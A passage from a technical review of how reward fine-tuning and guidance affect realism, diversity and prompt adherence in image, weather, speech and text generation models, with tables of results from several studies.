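| AWM | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| RAM with drift penalty | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| DFR, main variant | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| DFR, diversity bonus | 0.218 | 0.233 |

All these models started from the same base and reached about the same GenEval score, but the most diverse is more than twice as diverse as the least, so most of AWM's loss of diversity was avoidable. A stronger drift penalty alone couldn't close the gap, because RAM no longer reached 0.95 on GenEval once its penalty was a third stronger than in the table.

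At a score of 0.96, the best RAM version had a diversity of 0.174, while the three DFR variants ranged from 0.193 to 0.225. The 29% improvement that Passaro and colleagues highlight comes from the variant that rewards DreamSim diversity directly, although they measured it with a part of DreamSim that they didn't use in training. The main variant uses no such network and improved diversity by 13%. All three variants also stayed closer to the base model, with FIDs from it of 111 to 114, compared with 120 for RAM. These FIDs are high partly because each compares only 64 pictures with 64 others, so only the differences between methods are informative.

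Even the most diverse model is well below the base model's 0.302 on GenEval prompts. Some of that gap would remain under an ideal method. Suppose 60% of the base model's pictures pass, with a diversity of 0.25 among the passes and 0.30 among the failures. DreamSim diversity is a variance, so the difference between the two groups adds to the total. If the squared distance between their averages is 0.13, the total is

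$$0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.13 \approx 0.30.$$

If a model only stopped making mistakes, its diversity would then fall from 0.30 to 0.25, even though it could still produce every kind of correct picture it made before. Researchers could find the true figure by measuring diversity among only the base model's successful pictures, which would be a much better benchmark than the diversity of all its pictures.

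The loss of diversity on the general prompts is harder to justify. These prompts come from DrawBench, a separate collection, and the reward was never applied to images made from them, yet diversity fell from 0.274 to 0.240 at best. This loss isn't inherent in following instructions. When the researchers trained the same base model to draw legible text instead, the variant with the diversity bonus had a diversity of 0.281 on the general prompts, slightly above the base model's, while the best RAM version had 0.252. On the text prompts, diversity still fell from 0.258 to 0.224.

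DFR holds the model close to its base, errors included, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge.

### Conditional realism from one example per input

Conditional realism is hard to measure when each prompt comes with only one natural picture. Weather forecasting has the same difficulty, because each state of the atmosphere has only one recorded outcome. Jacq and colleagues applied their method to GenCast, a diffusion model that generates possible weather maps twelve hours ahead, and used a reward for pairs of forecasts. For two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the recorded outcome $y$, the error at each point of the map is

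$$\tfrac12\bigl(|y_1-y|+|y_2-y|\bigr) - \tfrac12\,|y_1-y_2|.$$

The first part measures accuracy, and the second lowers the error when the forecasts differ from each other. The average error over many outcomes is lowest when the forecasts have the same distribution as the weather. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that always forecasts 0.5 has an average error of 0.5, and so does one that always forecasts 1. A model that forecasts 0 or 1 at random has an average error of 0.25, because its two forecasts differ half the time. Scoring single forecasts by the distance $|y_1 - y|$ would give all three models 0.5.

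Fast copies of diffusion models tend to produce forecasts that are too similar. Training on this reward greatly improved their spread. The tuned copy was 7.5 times faster than the original GenCast and had a lower error on 93% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast time, compared with 75% for the best copy without the reward. Its advantage over the original grew for forecasts several days ahead, although training used only the next twelve hours, so it is unlikely that the model merely exploited the score.

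The reward doesn't conflict with conditional realism here because it measures conditional realism, though incompletely. It compares one variable at one place at a time, so a model could match every local distribution and still combine them into impossible weather maps.

### Choosing the distribution before training

Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, separate the choice of a target distribution from the training of the network. They generate a large bank of pictures with the base model, score them, and compute a weight $w$ for each picture. With a KL penalty and an ordinary reward, these are the weights of the tilted distribution. They then freeze the weights and continue the model's original training on its own pictures, multiplying each picture's loss $\ell$ by its weight. Since

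$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\,[\,w(y)\,\ell(y)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\beta}\,[\,\ell(y)\,],$$

this is the same as training on pictures drawn from the tilted distribution $q_\beta$.

The penalty takes effect when the pictures' weights are computed, and the network never receives the reward's gradient, so training can't steer it towards odd patterns that raise the score but never appeared in the bank. The network also has to reproduce every kind of picture that has a substantial weight, whereas ordinary reward training can succeed with only one kind. However, the method can't teach the network anything missing from the bank.

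The method also allows goals other than a high average score, such as raising the average of the worst fifth of scores. With that goal, the weights reduce the share of pictures that score below a threshold but are equal for all pictures above it, so good pictures keep their original proportions relative to one another.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older text-to-image model, with ten pictures for each of 100 prompts.

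| Model | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Three earlier methods | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Fenchel tilting | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The earlier methods lost diversity, but Fenchel tilting started from the same model and reached a higher reward without that loss. Two of the earlier methods also optimized the worst fifth of the scores, so the choice of goal doesn't explain their loss. By the test of whether another method can beat the measured frontier, the earlier methods caused the loss.

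The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Bobrin and colleagues evaluated each method only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. They also chose the checkpoint for their own method by its score on the evaluation prompts, but used the final checkpoint for the other methods. The rise in diversity from 0.33 to 0.35 is too small to count as an improvement.

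The gain in adherence is also uncertain. The average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt was 0.28 for every model, including the base, and HPSv2.1, another learned preference score, rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. Only ImageReward, which supplied the training signal, improved by a large amount. If most of that improvement comes from fitting one reward model rather than following instructions better, the experiment shows that reward can rise without reducing diversity, but it is weaker evidence on whether closer adherence would reduce diversity.

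## When can adherence and realism improve together?

Fine-tuning can improve adherence and realism together because base models don't match the natural distribution exactly. Some changes bring a model closer to that distribution, and a reward for adherence can favour those same changes. If a base model matched the distribution exactly, fine-tuning could only make it less realistic.

### How long a reward improves realism

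For a single prompt, let $p$ be the natural distribution and $b$ the base model. Suppose fine-tuning produces the tilted distribution with reward weight $\lambda$, the inverse of the penalty weight $\beta$:

$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{b(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

It helps here to measure realism by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\lambda)$, which is large when the model rarely produces outputs that are common in nature. Inserting the formula gives

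$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[r] + \log Z(\lambda),$$

and the slope of this distance as $\lambda$ grows is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r].$$

Putting more weight on the reward improves adherence and realism together as long as natural outputs score higher on average than the model's. Once the averages are equal, any further gain in reward makes the model's outputs less realistic. Researchers could estimate this turning point by scoring real photographs with the same reward model, although a poor training method may reduce realism before the model reaches it.

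In the earlier two-output example, the base model produces the rewarded output $a$ 70% of the time. If $a$ makes up 90% of natural output, the divergence falls from 0.12 to 0 as tilting raises the model's share of $a$ to 90%. Further tilting, to 99%, raises the divergence to 0.14, which is higher than the base model's.

With more than two outputs, some distance usually remains at the turning point, because a single reward corrects only some of the errors. For example, a reward for the right number of giraffes doesn't correct malformed legs.

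### The reward that leads to the natural distribution

One reward removes the whole distance:

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{b(y)}$$

The log ratio $\log(p/b)$ is positive for outputs the base model $b$ produces too rarely relative to the target distribution $p$, and negative for those it produces too often. Tilting $b$ by this log ratio with a weight of 1 multiplies $b$ by $p/b$, which gives exactly $p$.

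The drift penalty is essential here because without it, this reward, like any fixed score for single pictures, would lead to endless copies of the highest-scoring picture.

Nobody can compute the two densities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Show it equal numbers of natural and generated pictures, and train it to give the probability $D$ that a picture is natural. The best possible classifier gives $D = p/(p+b)$, so its logit is the ideal reward:

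$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{b(y)}$$

If a kind of picture is three times as common in nature as in the model's output, the classifier gives it a 75% probability of being real. Its logit is $\log 3$, so tilting triples its share of the model's output.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) turns this into a training method called Discriminator-Guided RL (DRL). It needs only photographs and the model's own pictures, not human ratings.

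### Why base models have errors left to correct

The image models in Beltran-Velez and colleagues' experiments learn from photographs mixed with noise. The network predicts the direction from the noise to the photograph, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. A network with unlimited capacity and perfect training would reproduce the natural distribution, but they argue that even a small remaining error can do a lot of damage.

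Part of the problem is that training measures the error on noisy photographs, while generation starts from noise and continues from the network's own half-finished pictures. An early mistake leads to inputs unlike those in training, where further mistakes can build up. The researchers give a Gaussian example in which the squared error is equally small at every noise level. When the mixing schedule is linear and the data's standard deviation and the squared error are both 0.01, the generated numbers spread 1.7 times as widely as the data. As the data gets narrower, this factor grows without limit, while the training error stays the same.

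Squared error is also a poor guide to what people notice. A few pixels can decide whether a hand looks well formed, and they hardly affect the loss. The researchers prove that if the predicted direction is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the average of a score between 0 and 1 differs from its natural average by at most

$$\varepsilon\,L_r\,\frac{e^{L_v}-1}{L_v},$$

where $L_r$ limits how quickly the score changes with the picture and $L_v$ limits how quickly the correct direction does. If the score can jump from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01, $L_r$ is at least 100. With $L_r = 100$, $L_v = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the limit is 0.86, which guarantees almost nothing.

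These are worst cases, and real networks may do much better, so a copying experiment is more persuasive. The researchers used the ordinary loss to train a second network on pictures from a model they had corrected with DRL. Both networks had the same architecture, so the copy could in principle match the original exactly. After 900,000 steps and about 52 million pictures, over 150 times as many as DRL had used, the copy's pictures were still clearly further from real photographs than the original's. Neither capacity nor a shortage of data explains that gap, which leaves the training procedure as the explanation.

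### Correcting a model with a discriminator

DRL first trains the discriminator, a linear layer on top of frozen DINOv2 features that also takes the picture's class into account. The method then fine-tunes the image model for 3,000 steps, compared with more than a million for the original training of such models. The reward is the discriminator's logit, and a KL penalty discourages drift. The fine-tuning algorithm, adjoint matching, sends the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps to find how each step should change.

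The frozen features determine what the method can correct. Let $\phi(y)$ be the features of picture $y$. With an exact discriminator and a weight of 1, the target is the distribution with the least drift whose features are distributed like those of photographs. To see why, split the drift into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b) = \mathrm{KL}(q^\phi\,\|\,b^\phi) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q^\phi}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,b(\cdot\mid z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

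Here $q^\phi$ and $b^\phi$ are the distributions of the features. Matching the features of photographs determines the first part. The second part is zero only if the model leaves unchanged whatever the features don't capture. For example, if the features describe shapes but not film grain, the shapes become natural and the grain for each shape stays the same.

This restriction was essential. A discriminator that learned its own features from scratch reached 95% accuracy on pictures from REPA, one of the base models. With equal numbers of real and generated pictures, that implies a total variation distance of at least 0.9, so by this measure the base model's output was very far from real pictures. Yet this discriminator was the least useful reward of the four designs compared. It could separate the two sets by traces that have little to do with how a picture looks.

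Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied DRL to four models trained on ImageNet. The table gives two measures of the distance between real photographs and the images these models generate without guidance. One is FID, and the other applies the same formula to features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2.

| Base model | FID before | FID after | DINOv3 distance before | DINOv3 distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
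| SiT | 9.38 | 2.62 | 88.2 | 19.3 |
| JiT | 7.16 | 2.73 | 33.9 | 11.3 |
| REPA | 6.48 | 2.14 | 63.9 | 15.6 |
| RAE | 1.31 | 1.29 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Each "after" value uses the reward weight that gave the lowest distance, so the two SiT results come from different models, with weights of 1 and 20. The SiT model with a weight of 1 still improved greatly on both measures, with an FID of 2.62 and a DINOv3 distance of 43.8.

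At a reward weight of 10, DRL also raised every base model's scores on four reward models of human preference that it had not used. The gains were largest for SiT and REPA. Three of these reward models also take a text prompt, here "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so their scores partly measure adherence. Adherence and realism therefore improved together, as expected if photographs score higher than a base model's malformed animals.

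### Where the method falls short

When each model also used its best guidance setting, DRL reduced the distance in 14 of 16 combinations of model and feature network. The two exceptions were SiT and REPA with features from Inception, the network used to compute the usual FID, where the distance rose slightly. Inception features also worked poorly in the discriminator. Training REPA with them lowered its FID only from 6.43 to 5.68, while DINOv2 features lowered it to 2.14. The researchers suspect that Inception, which was trained only to classify objects, doesn't represent visual quality in a form that a linear layer can use.

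The effect on variety is less clear than the effect on distance. For SiT with a reward weight of 10, coverage in DINOv2 features rose from 0.45 to 0.78 and precision from 0.47 to 0.73, but recall fell from 0.62 to 0.51. Recall is the share of natural pictures that fall inside the balls when they are drawn around generated pictures instead of natural ones. Scattered, unnatural pictures have large balls, which can inflate a poor model's recall. Some of the fall may therefore be harmless, but the corrected model may also have stopped generating some unusual pictures.

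Too large a reward weight does reduce variety. With an exact density ratio, a weight of $\lambda$ leads to

$$q_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)^\lambda\, b(y)^{1-\lambda},$$

which overshoots nature for any weight above 1. If the base model produces something too rarely, the tuned model produces it too often. In practice the DINOv2 distance was usually lowest at weights of 5 to 10. At 20 coverage dropped, and at 40 the model collapsed towards pictures that scored well with the discriminator.

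The best weight was probably above 1 because the learned reward was weaker than the true ratio. For the larger weights, the researchers penalised discriminators whose output changed sharply with the picture, which flattens the reward. Without that penalty, a weight of 10 also made the model collapse.

### Preference training after the correction

People prefer well-formed faces but may also prefer bright colours, so a preference reward trained on their ratings can favour both. Tuning a flawed base model on this reward can repair its faces and oversaturate its pictures in the same run. If DRL repairs the faces first, the preference reward has less to correct.

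Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested this by training on ImageReward at three strengths, starting from either the base model or its corrected version. They plotted HPSv2, a preference score they hadn't trained on, against the pictures' average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. Models trained from the corrected version scored higher at similar values of all five statistics. When training started from the base model, weak training left a dog with a malformed face, while strong training fixed some such errors but made the pictures visibly brighter and whiter.

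The base model's frontier therefore did not limit that reward. The evidence on realism is thin, though, because pictures can match photographs on five averages and still be unnatural in other ways. Measuring the frontier of preference score against FID would have been a stronger test.

### Classifier-free guidance

Many image generators also exaggerate the prompt when they generate a picture, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the clean picture twice, once with the prompt ($D_{\text{prompt}}$) and once without it ($D_{\text{none}}$). The sampler then moves past the first prediction, away from the second:

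$$D_w = D_{\text{none}} + w\,(D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{none}})$$

A weight of $w = 1$ means no guidance, and larger weights make the prompt count for more. With $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the picture, the density that guidance is meant to sample is

$$q_w(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p(y\mid x)^w\,p(y)^{1-w} \;\propto\; p(y)\,p(x\mid y)^w.$$

The last factor is the probability that picture $y$ belongs to prompt $x$, so this is again a tilted distribution, with $\log p(x\mid y)$ as the reward. When the weight is 1, it is the natural distribution for the prompt. For a perfect model, any larger weight therefore increases adherence but reduces conditional realism.

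Suppose a picture is a single number, with $p(y) = N(0,4)$ over all prompts and $p(y\mid x) = N(2,1)$ for one prompt, where the second value is the variance. With a weight of 3, the inverse variance of the tilted density is $3\times 1 - 2\times\tfrac14 = 2.5$, so its variance is 0.4. Its mean is $(3\times 2)/2.5 = 2.4$. Natural outputs for this prompt have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the tilted density is narrower and its mean is further from 0, the average over all prompts.

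### Guidance misses its own target

The sampler doesn't produce that density. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain that a diffusion model can sample a distribution only if it follows noisy versions of it from step to step. Guidance combines two noisy distributions at each step, and the result isn't a noisy version of the intended density.

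In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to the intended density gives a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 1.4. Combining the two noisy distributions with a weight of 3 instead gives a mean of 2.73 and a variance of 0.91, so guidance already makes the mean too high and the variance too small at this step. Following all the guided steps from pure noise gives $N(3, 1/16)$ instead of the intended $N(2.4, 0.4)$.

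The score in the table is the average of $\log\,[p(y\mid x)/p(y)]$, which differs from the reward only by a constant. The last column is the KL divergence from natural outputs for the prompt.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Intended, weight 3 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| Sampled, weight 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
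| Intended, weight 8 | 2.56 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.65 |

The average sample lies beyond 2.67, the value that most strongly indicates the prompt. With a weight of 8, the intended density reaches the same score with less than half the divergence. So even with perfect networks, the sampling method causes more than half of the lost realism, and the rest is the unavoidable part of the tradeoff.

Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, found the same pattern in a two-dimensional example with two classes. The clusters of guided samples were tighter and further apart than those in the intended density, and at a guidance weight of 5 some samples landed where data are rare.

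They then looked for a better schedule, with a separate weight for each step. They minimized the KL divergence from the sampler's actual output distribution to the intended one, estimating it from sampled trajectories. The learned schedules use weak guidance at first, when the picture is mostly noise, and stronger guidance in the middle. The table compares them with constant weights on Stable Diffusion XL, using captions from the COCO photo collection.

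| Average weight | FID, constant | FID, learned | CLIP score, constant | CLIP score, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 0.3570 | 0.3578 |
| 7 | 25.08 | 24.69 | 0.3610 | 0.3614 |
| 9 | 26.07 | 25.38 | 0.3616 | 0.3620 |

With constant guidance, a higher weight raises adherence and reduces realism, as the theory predicts. The learned schedules give a better tradeoff. At an average weight of 7, the learned schedule has almost the same CLIP score as constant guidance at 9, but its FID is 1.4 points lower. The differences are small, and the FIDs come from only 5,000 images. On ImageNet, the learned schedule reached an FID of 1.45, compared with 1.83 for the best constant weight, but a simple hand-set schedule did slightly better, at 1.40.

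Strong early guidance can even reduce adherence. For the prompt "a photo of four cups", a constant guidance weight of 9 turned a vague dark area into a fifth cup early on, and later steps sharpened that cup instead of removing it. The learned schedule left the area vague for longer, and the final picture had four cups.

### Guiding a model with a weaker copy

Moderate guidance often improves FID, even though it would move a perfect model's samples away from the distribution of real images. Karras and colleagues attribute the improvement to errors in the networks. Training heavily penalises a model for missing any photograph, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and produces some broken pictures. Without a prompt, the model has a harder task and spreads its probability even more widely. In their small ImageNet-512 model, the FID is 2.56 with class labels and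 11.67 without them. Moving away from the unprompted prediction therefore strengthens the prompt's effect and pulls samples back from regions where pictures look broken.

Autoguidance separates the two effects by replacing the version without a prompt with a smaller, less-trained version of the same model that receives the same prompt. When the two models' predictions differ, the difference indicates the direction in which more training and capacity improved the prediction, and the sampler goes further in that direction. Autoguidance has no effect where the predictions agree.

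A short calculation shows when this works. Let $D$ be the correct prediction, and suppose the main network is off by $e$ and the weaker one by $k$ times as much in the same direction. The guided prediction is then

$$w(D+e) + (1-w)(D+ke) = D + \bigl[w + (1-w)k\bigr]e.$$

The error disappears at $w = k/(k-1)$. For example, if the weaker network's errors are twice as large as the stronger network's ($k = 2$), a weight of 2 removes the error. If this holds at every step, the sampler produces the natural distribution for the prompt, so it gains realism without losing any variety.

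Karras and colleagues tested a case close to this one by damaging a good model. They raised the noise in its inputs by 10% for the main network and by 20% for the weaker one, which gave FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73. Autoguidance restored the undamaged model's FID of 2.56 at the best guidance weight, 2.00. When they damaged the two networks in different ways, guidance didn't help.

Real networks don't have such tidy errors, but the gains were still large. Each value in the table is the best FID found.

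| Model | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Small, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| Largest, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

These results show that better quality doesn't have to reduce variety, since a model that kept producing the same few pictures would have a high FID. In the example pictures, classifier-free guidance pushed the output towards a few standard views of each class, while autoguidance kept more unusual compositions. However, the researchers didn't measure variety or adherence separately. For a text-to-image model, they show only examples that blend the two kinds of guidance. Blending them could let a user adjust the emphasis on the prompt and the picture quality independently.

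### A loss of variety unrelated to the prompt

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for a case in which the prompt allows several kinds of picture. They model these kinds as Gaussian clusters with equal spread, all at the same distance from a centre, and pictures generated without a prompt as a single Gaussian around that centre. In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the centre by the guidance weight, which exaggerates the cluster's features. It also favours outputs near the one picture that the sampler would produce if its starting noise were zero.

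The second effect changes how often equally correct pictures appear. The researchers tested it on the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts that produced two kinds of picture about equally often without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance grew stronger, the kind that matched the zero-noise picture became more common, though the other kind didn't disappear. A bird facing left fits the prompt "a bird" as well as one facing right, so this loss of variety doesn't improve adherence.

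### Where the gains run out

All these joint improvements depend on errors in the model. If the base model matched the distribution of natural outputs, the density ratio would be 1 for every output, the ideal reward would be zero everywhere, and a discriminator would do no better than chance. For any other reward, the turning point would be at the start of training, because natural outputs and the model's outputs would already have the same average score.

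The experiments are consistent with this. DRL reduced SiT's initial FID of 9.38 by 72%, but reduced RAE's initial FID of 1.31 by less than 2%. RAE's DINOv2 distance fell from 37.5 to 20.6, however, so a model with little room to improve on one measure can have much more on another. Autoguidance reduced FID by 48% for the small 512-pixel model and by 35% for the largest. The classifier-free guidance weight with the lowest FID was 1.4 for the small model and 1.2 for the largest, and would be exactly 1 for a perfect model. Pfrommer and colleagues likewise expect that guidance may become less useful as models get better at generating without prompts.

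These comparisons involve few models, and those models differ in other ways besides how far their output is from natural photographs. The theory is firmer about where the gains must end. With a pass-or-fail checker, even a perfect method must lose some conditional realism to exceed the pass rate of natural photographs.

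## Does instruction training make speech and text less natural?

A speech model reading a sentence aloud has to get the words right and deliver them with natural pitch, rhythm and stress, which linguists call prosody. A speech recogniser can check the words automatically, but no automatic check for prosody is reliable. Developers who train only on what a program can reliably check therefore leave out prosody, which is a large part of the task.

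### Clear words in a flat voice

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a Korean speech model for call centres. Their base model was trained on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours from a single speaker. They fine-tuned it with GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts. The reward combined a likelihood score with how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed the output, and neither part targeted prosody.

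The researchers also tried three rounds of DPO, each time training the current model on 200 human preferences between its recordings. Finally, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings.

| Model | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
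| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO removed about a quarter of the errors but narrowed the range of pitch until the speech was nearly monotone. Listeners would prefer the base model's recording about 91% of the time, based on a gap of 396 Elo points. Adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker made the results worse, because the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

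Shin and colleagues conclude that preference training restored prosody with competitive error rates. But the DPO rounds started from the base model, which had never lost its prosody, so they show how to avoid the collapse rather than how to repair it. Only round 2 scored above the base model, and its 40-point lead corresponds to being preferred 56% of the time. Each of the nine rated systems was in about 130 comparisons, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

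### Does accuracy require a flat voice?

Among the base, GRPO and round-2 models, each reduction in errors comes with a lower rating, but the task doesn't obviously require this tradeoff. Suppose the base model reads each sentence without a transcription error 70% of the time. Regenerating each sentence until the recogniser finds no error would remove every error, with a drift from the base model of only $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$ nats. The accepted readings would keep their original melodies.

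The transcription reward would flatten the speech only if the recogniser failed mainly on lively readings. Researchers could check this by comparing the pitch range of the base model's correct and incorrect readings. If the ranges are alike, the reward doesn't require a monotone voice, and the training method caused the flattening. The likelihood score may also have contributed. The most probable reading of a sentence may well be a flat one, just as the most probable sequence of tosses of a coin biased towards heads is all heads.

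Shin and colleagues blame the reward, not the algorithm, but their comparison can't separate the two. The DPO models had a different reward, a different algorithm and far less training, with 200 preference pairs per round instead of 1.6 million prompts. Part of their advantage may come from staying closer to the base model.

### A better reward for emotional speech

Emotional speech allows a cleaner comparison. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the speech model CosyVoice2 to read a sentence in one of five emotions, with a reward from a network that recognises emotions. They first used an existing method, DiffRO, which sends the recogniser's gradient back into the speech model. The model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the recogniser misclassified as emotion.

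They then made the recogniser harder to fool in three ways. They softened its training labels to prevent overconfidence, mixed snippets of other recordings into each example, adjusting the label to match, and trained it to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its internal features. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Expressiveness | Naturalness |
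|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Trained on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Robust reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

With the ordinary reward model, expressiveness rose and naturalness stayed about the same or fell slightly. With the robust reward model, both ratings rose clearly above the untuned model's. This shows that the untuned model and the first tuned one both still had room to improve in expressiveness and naturalness together. A researcher who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that more expression leaves no room for better naturalness.

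The advantage over the other tuned versions is less certain, because the naturalness intervals overlap. The experiment also doesn't show at what point following instructions would begin to conflict with sounding natural. Listeners didn't rate human recordings in this test, and their ratings don't measure variety.

### Scores above those of human speech

In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to imitate a voice from a short sample. Training on one reward often raised that score but lowered others, so they combined rewards for speaker similarity, transcription accuracy and predicted sound quality. They divided each reward by its standard deviation so that the one that varied most would not dominate.

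The comparison also includes human recordings and existing systems without this training. A speaker-recognition network measures similarity, meaning how closely the voice in a recording matches the sample.

| Source | Character errors, Mandarin | Similarity, Mandarin | Word errors, English | Similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.26% | 0.755 | 2.14% | 0.734 |
| Seed-TTS | 1.12% | 0.796 | 2.25% | 0.762 |
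| F5-TTS | 1.56% | 0.741 | 1.83% | 0.647 |

Seed-TTS's imitations resemble the sample more closely than a second recording of the same speaker does, with an average similarity score of 0.796 compared with 0.755. People vary from one recording to the next, so a perfectly realistic imitation would also average 0.755. Increasing the similarity further would probably make the imitations less realistic, although listeners might not notice.

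The same check would help interpret the Korean experiment. If human recordings of the test sentences also had an error rate of about 2.9%, fewer errors would not have made the base model's speech more realistic. If the human rate were 1%, accuracy and realism could have improved together.

### Three continuations of the same opening

For text, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models with human writing. The researchers took the openings of 100 texts in each of five fields: scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They compared the original human continuation of each opening with one from a base model and one from its tuned version. They kept only generated continuations whose length was within 20% of the human one.

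Their first measure looks for word sequences that also occur in a large collection of text from before 2023. For each position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, let $\ell_i$ be the length of the longest sequence starting there that occurs in the collection. The overlap density is the average:

$$\rho = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i$$

If the collection contains a four-word text in full, the lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.5. If it contains only its pairs of neighbouring words, the density is 1.75.

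Human text had the highest density in all five fields, followed by the base models and then the tuned ones. The same order held for the share of words in matching sequences of at least ten words. The gap between human and generated text is hard to interpret, because the collection shares some sources with the human texts, and the gap was largest where the sources overlapped most. A model could also raise its score by reciting memorised passages. The measure therefore captures closeness to existing wording, which is only one part of realism.

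The second measure was the share of texts that AI detectors flagged. Of two commercial detectors, Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models', and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't show this pattern, and it also wrongly flagged more human texts.

Pangram flags 98.5% of tuned texts and 9.2% of base texts, which implies that the two distributions are at least $0.985 - 0.092 = 0.893$ apart in total variation. If Pangram flags human texts no more often than base texts, tuned texts are at least that far from human texts too. The low rate for base texts doesn't prove that they are close to human writing.

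Anand and colleagues filtered degenerate samples out of the base-model texts and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rank the rest by how degenerate they were. This makes it unlikely that base-model text escaped detection because it was broken, but it also means that 9.2% isn't the rate for everything a base model writes.

The prompts differed too. Base models received the opening as plain text, while tuned models received an instruction with a title, topic or summary and a shorter piece of the opening. When three pairs of models received identical plain-text prompts, the tuned models' detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher, so the prompts explain only part of the gap.

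### Selection alone would have to be very strict

The tuned models might only be choosing the best of what their base models already write. Suppose a share $s$ of the base texts is acceptable and the tuned model produces only those, in their original proportions. Each acceptable text becomes $1/s$ times as probable, so the flagged share can rise from 9.2% to at most $9.2\%/s$. It can reach 98.5% only if $s$ is at most 9.3%.

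That is possible if the standard is demanding. In a smaller comparison, a language model judged the tuned texts more relevant than the base texts 97% of the time and more fluent 94% of the time, counting ties as half. But if any competent continuation is acceptable, it's hard to believe that more than 90% of the filtered base texts fail. The calculation is rough because it pools several models and ignores the difference in prompts, but it suggests that tuning did more than remove bad continuations.

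The tuned texts may also be more relevant simply because only the tuned models received the title, topic or summary. Anand and colleagues show that the AI-like style of many models can be greatly reduced while their texts stay relevant to the prompt, so relevance doesn't require all of that style.

### A study that found no significant change

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It counted how often 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in 1,000 texts from each model. It then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human-written text, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. The table compares the average ratio for four pairs of models.

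| Model pair | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The high p-values are weak evidence for Mahapatra's conclusion that tuning doesn't cause the AI-like style, because the test has very little power. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, including a thirteenfold increase for OLMo that the test didn't detect.

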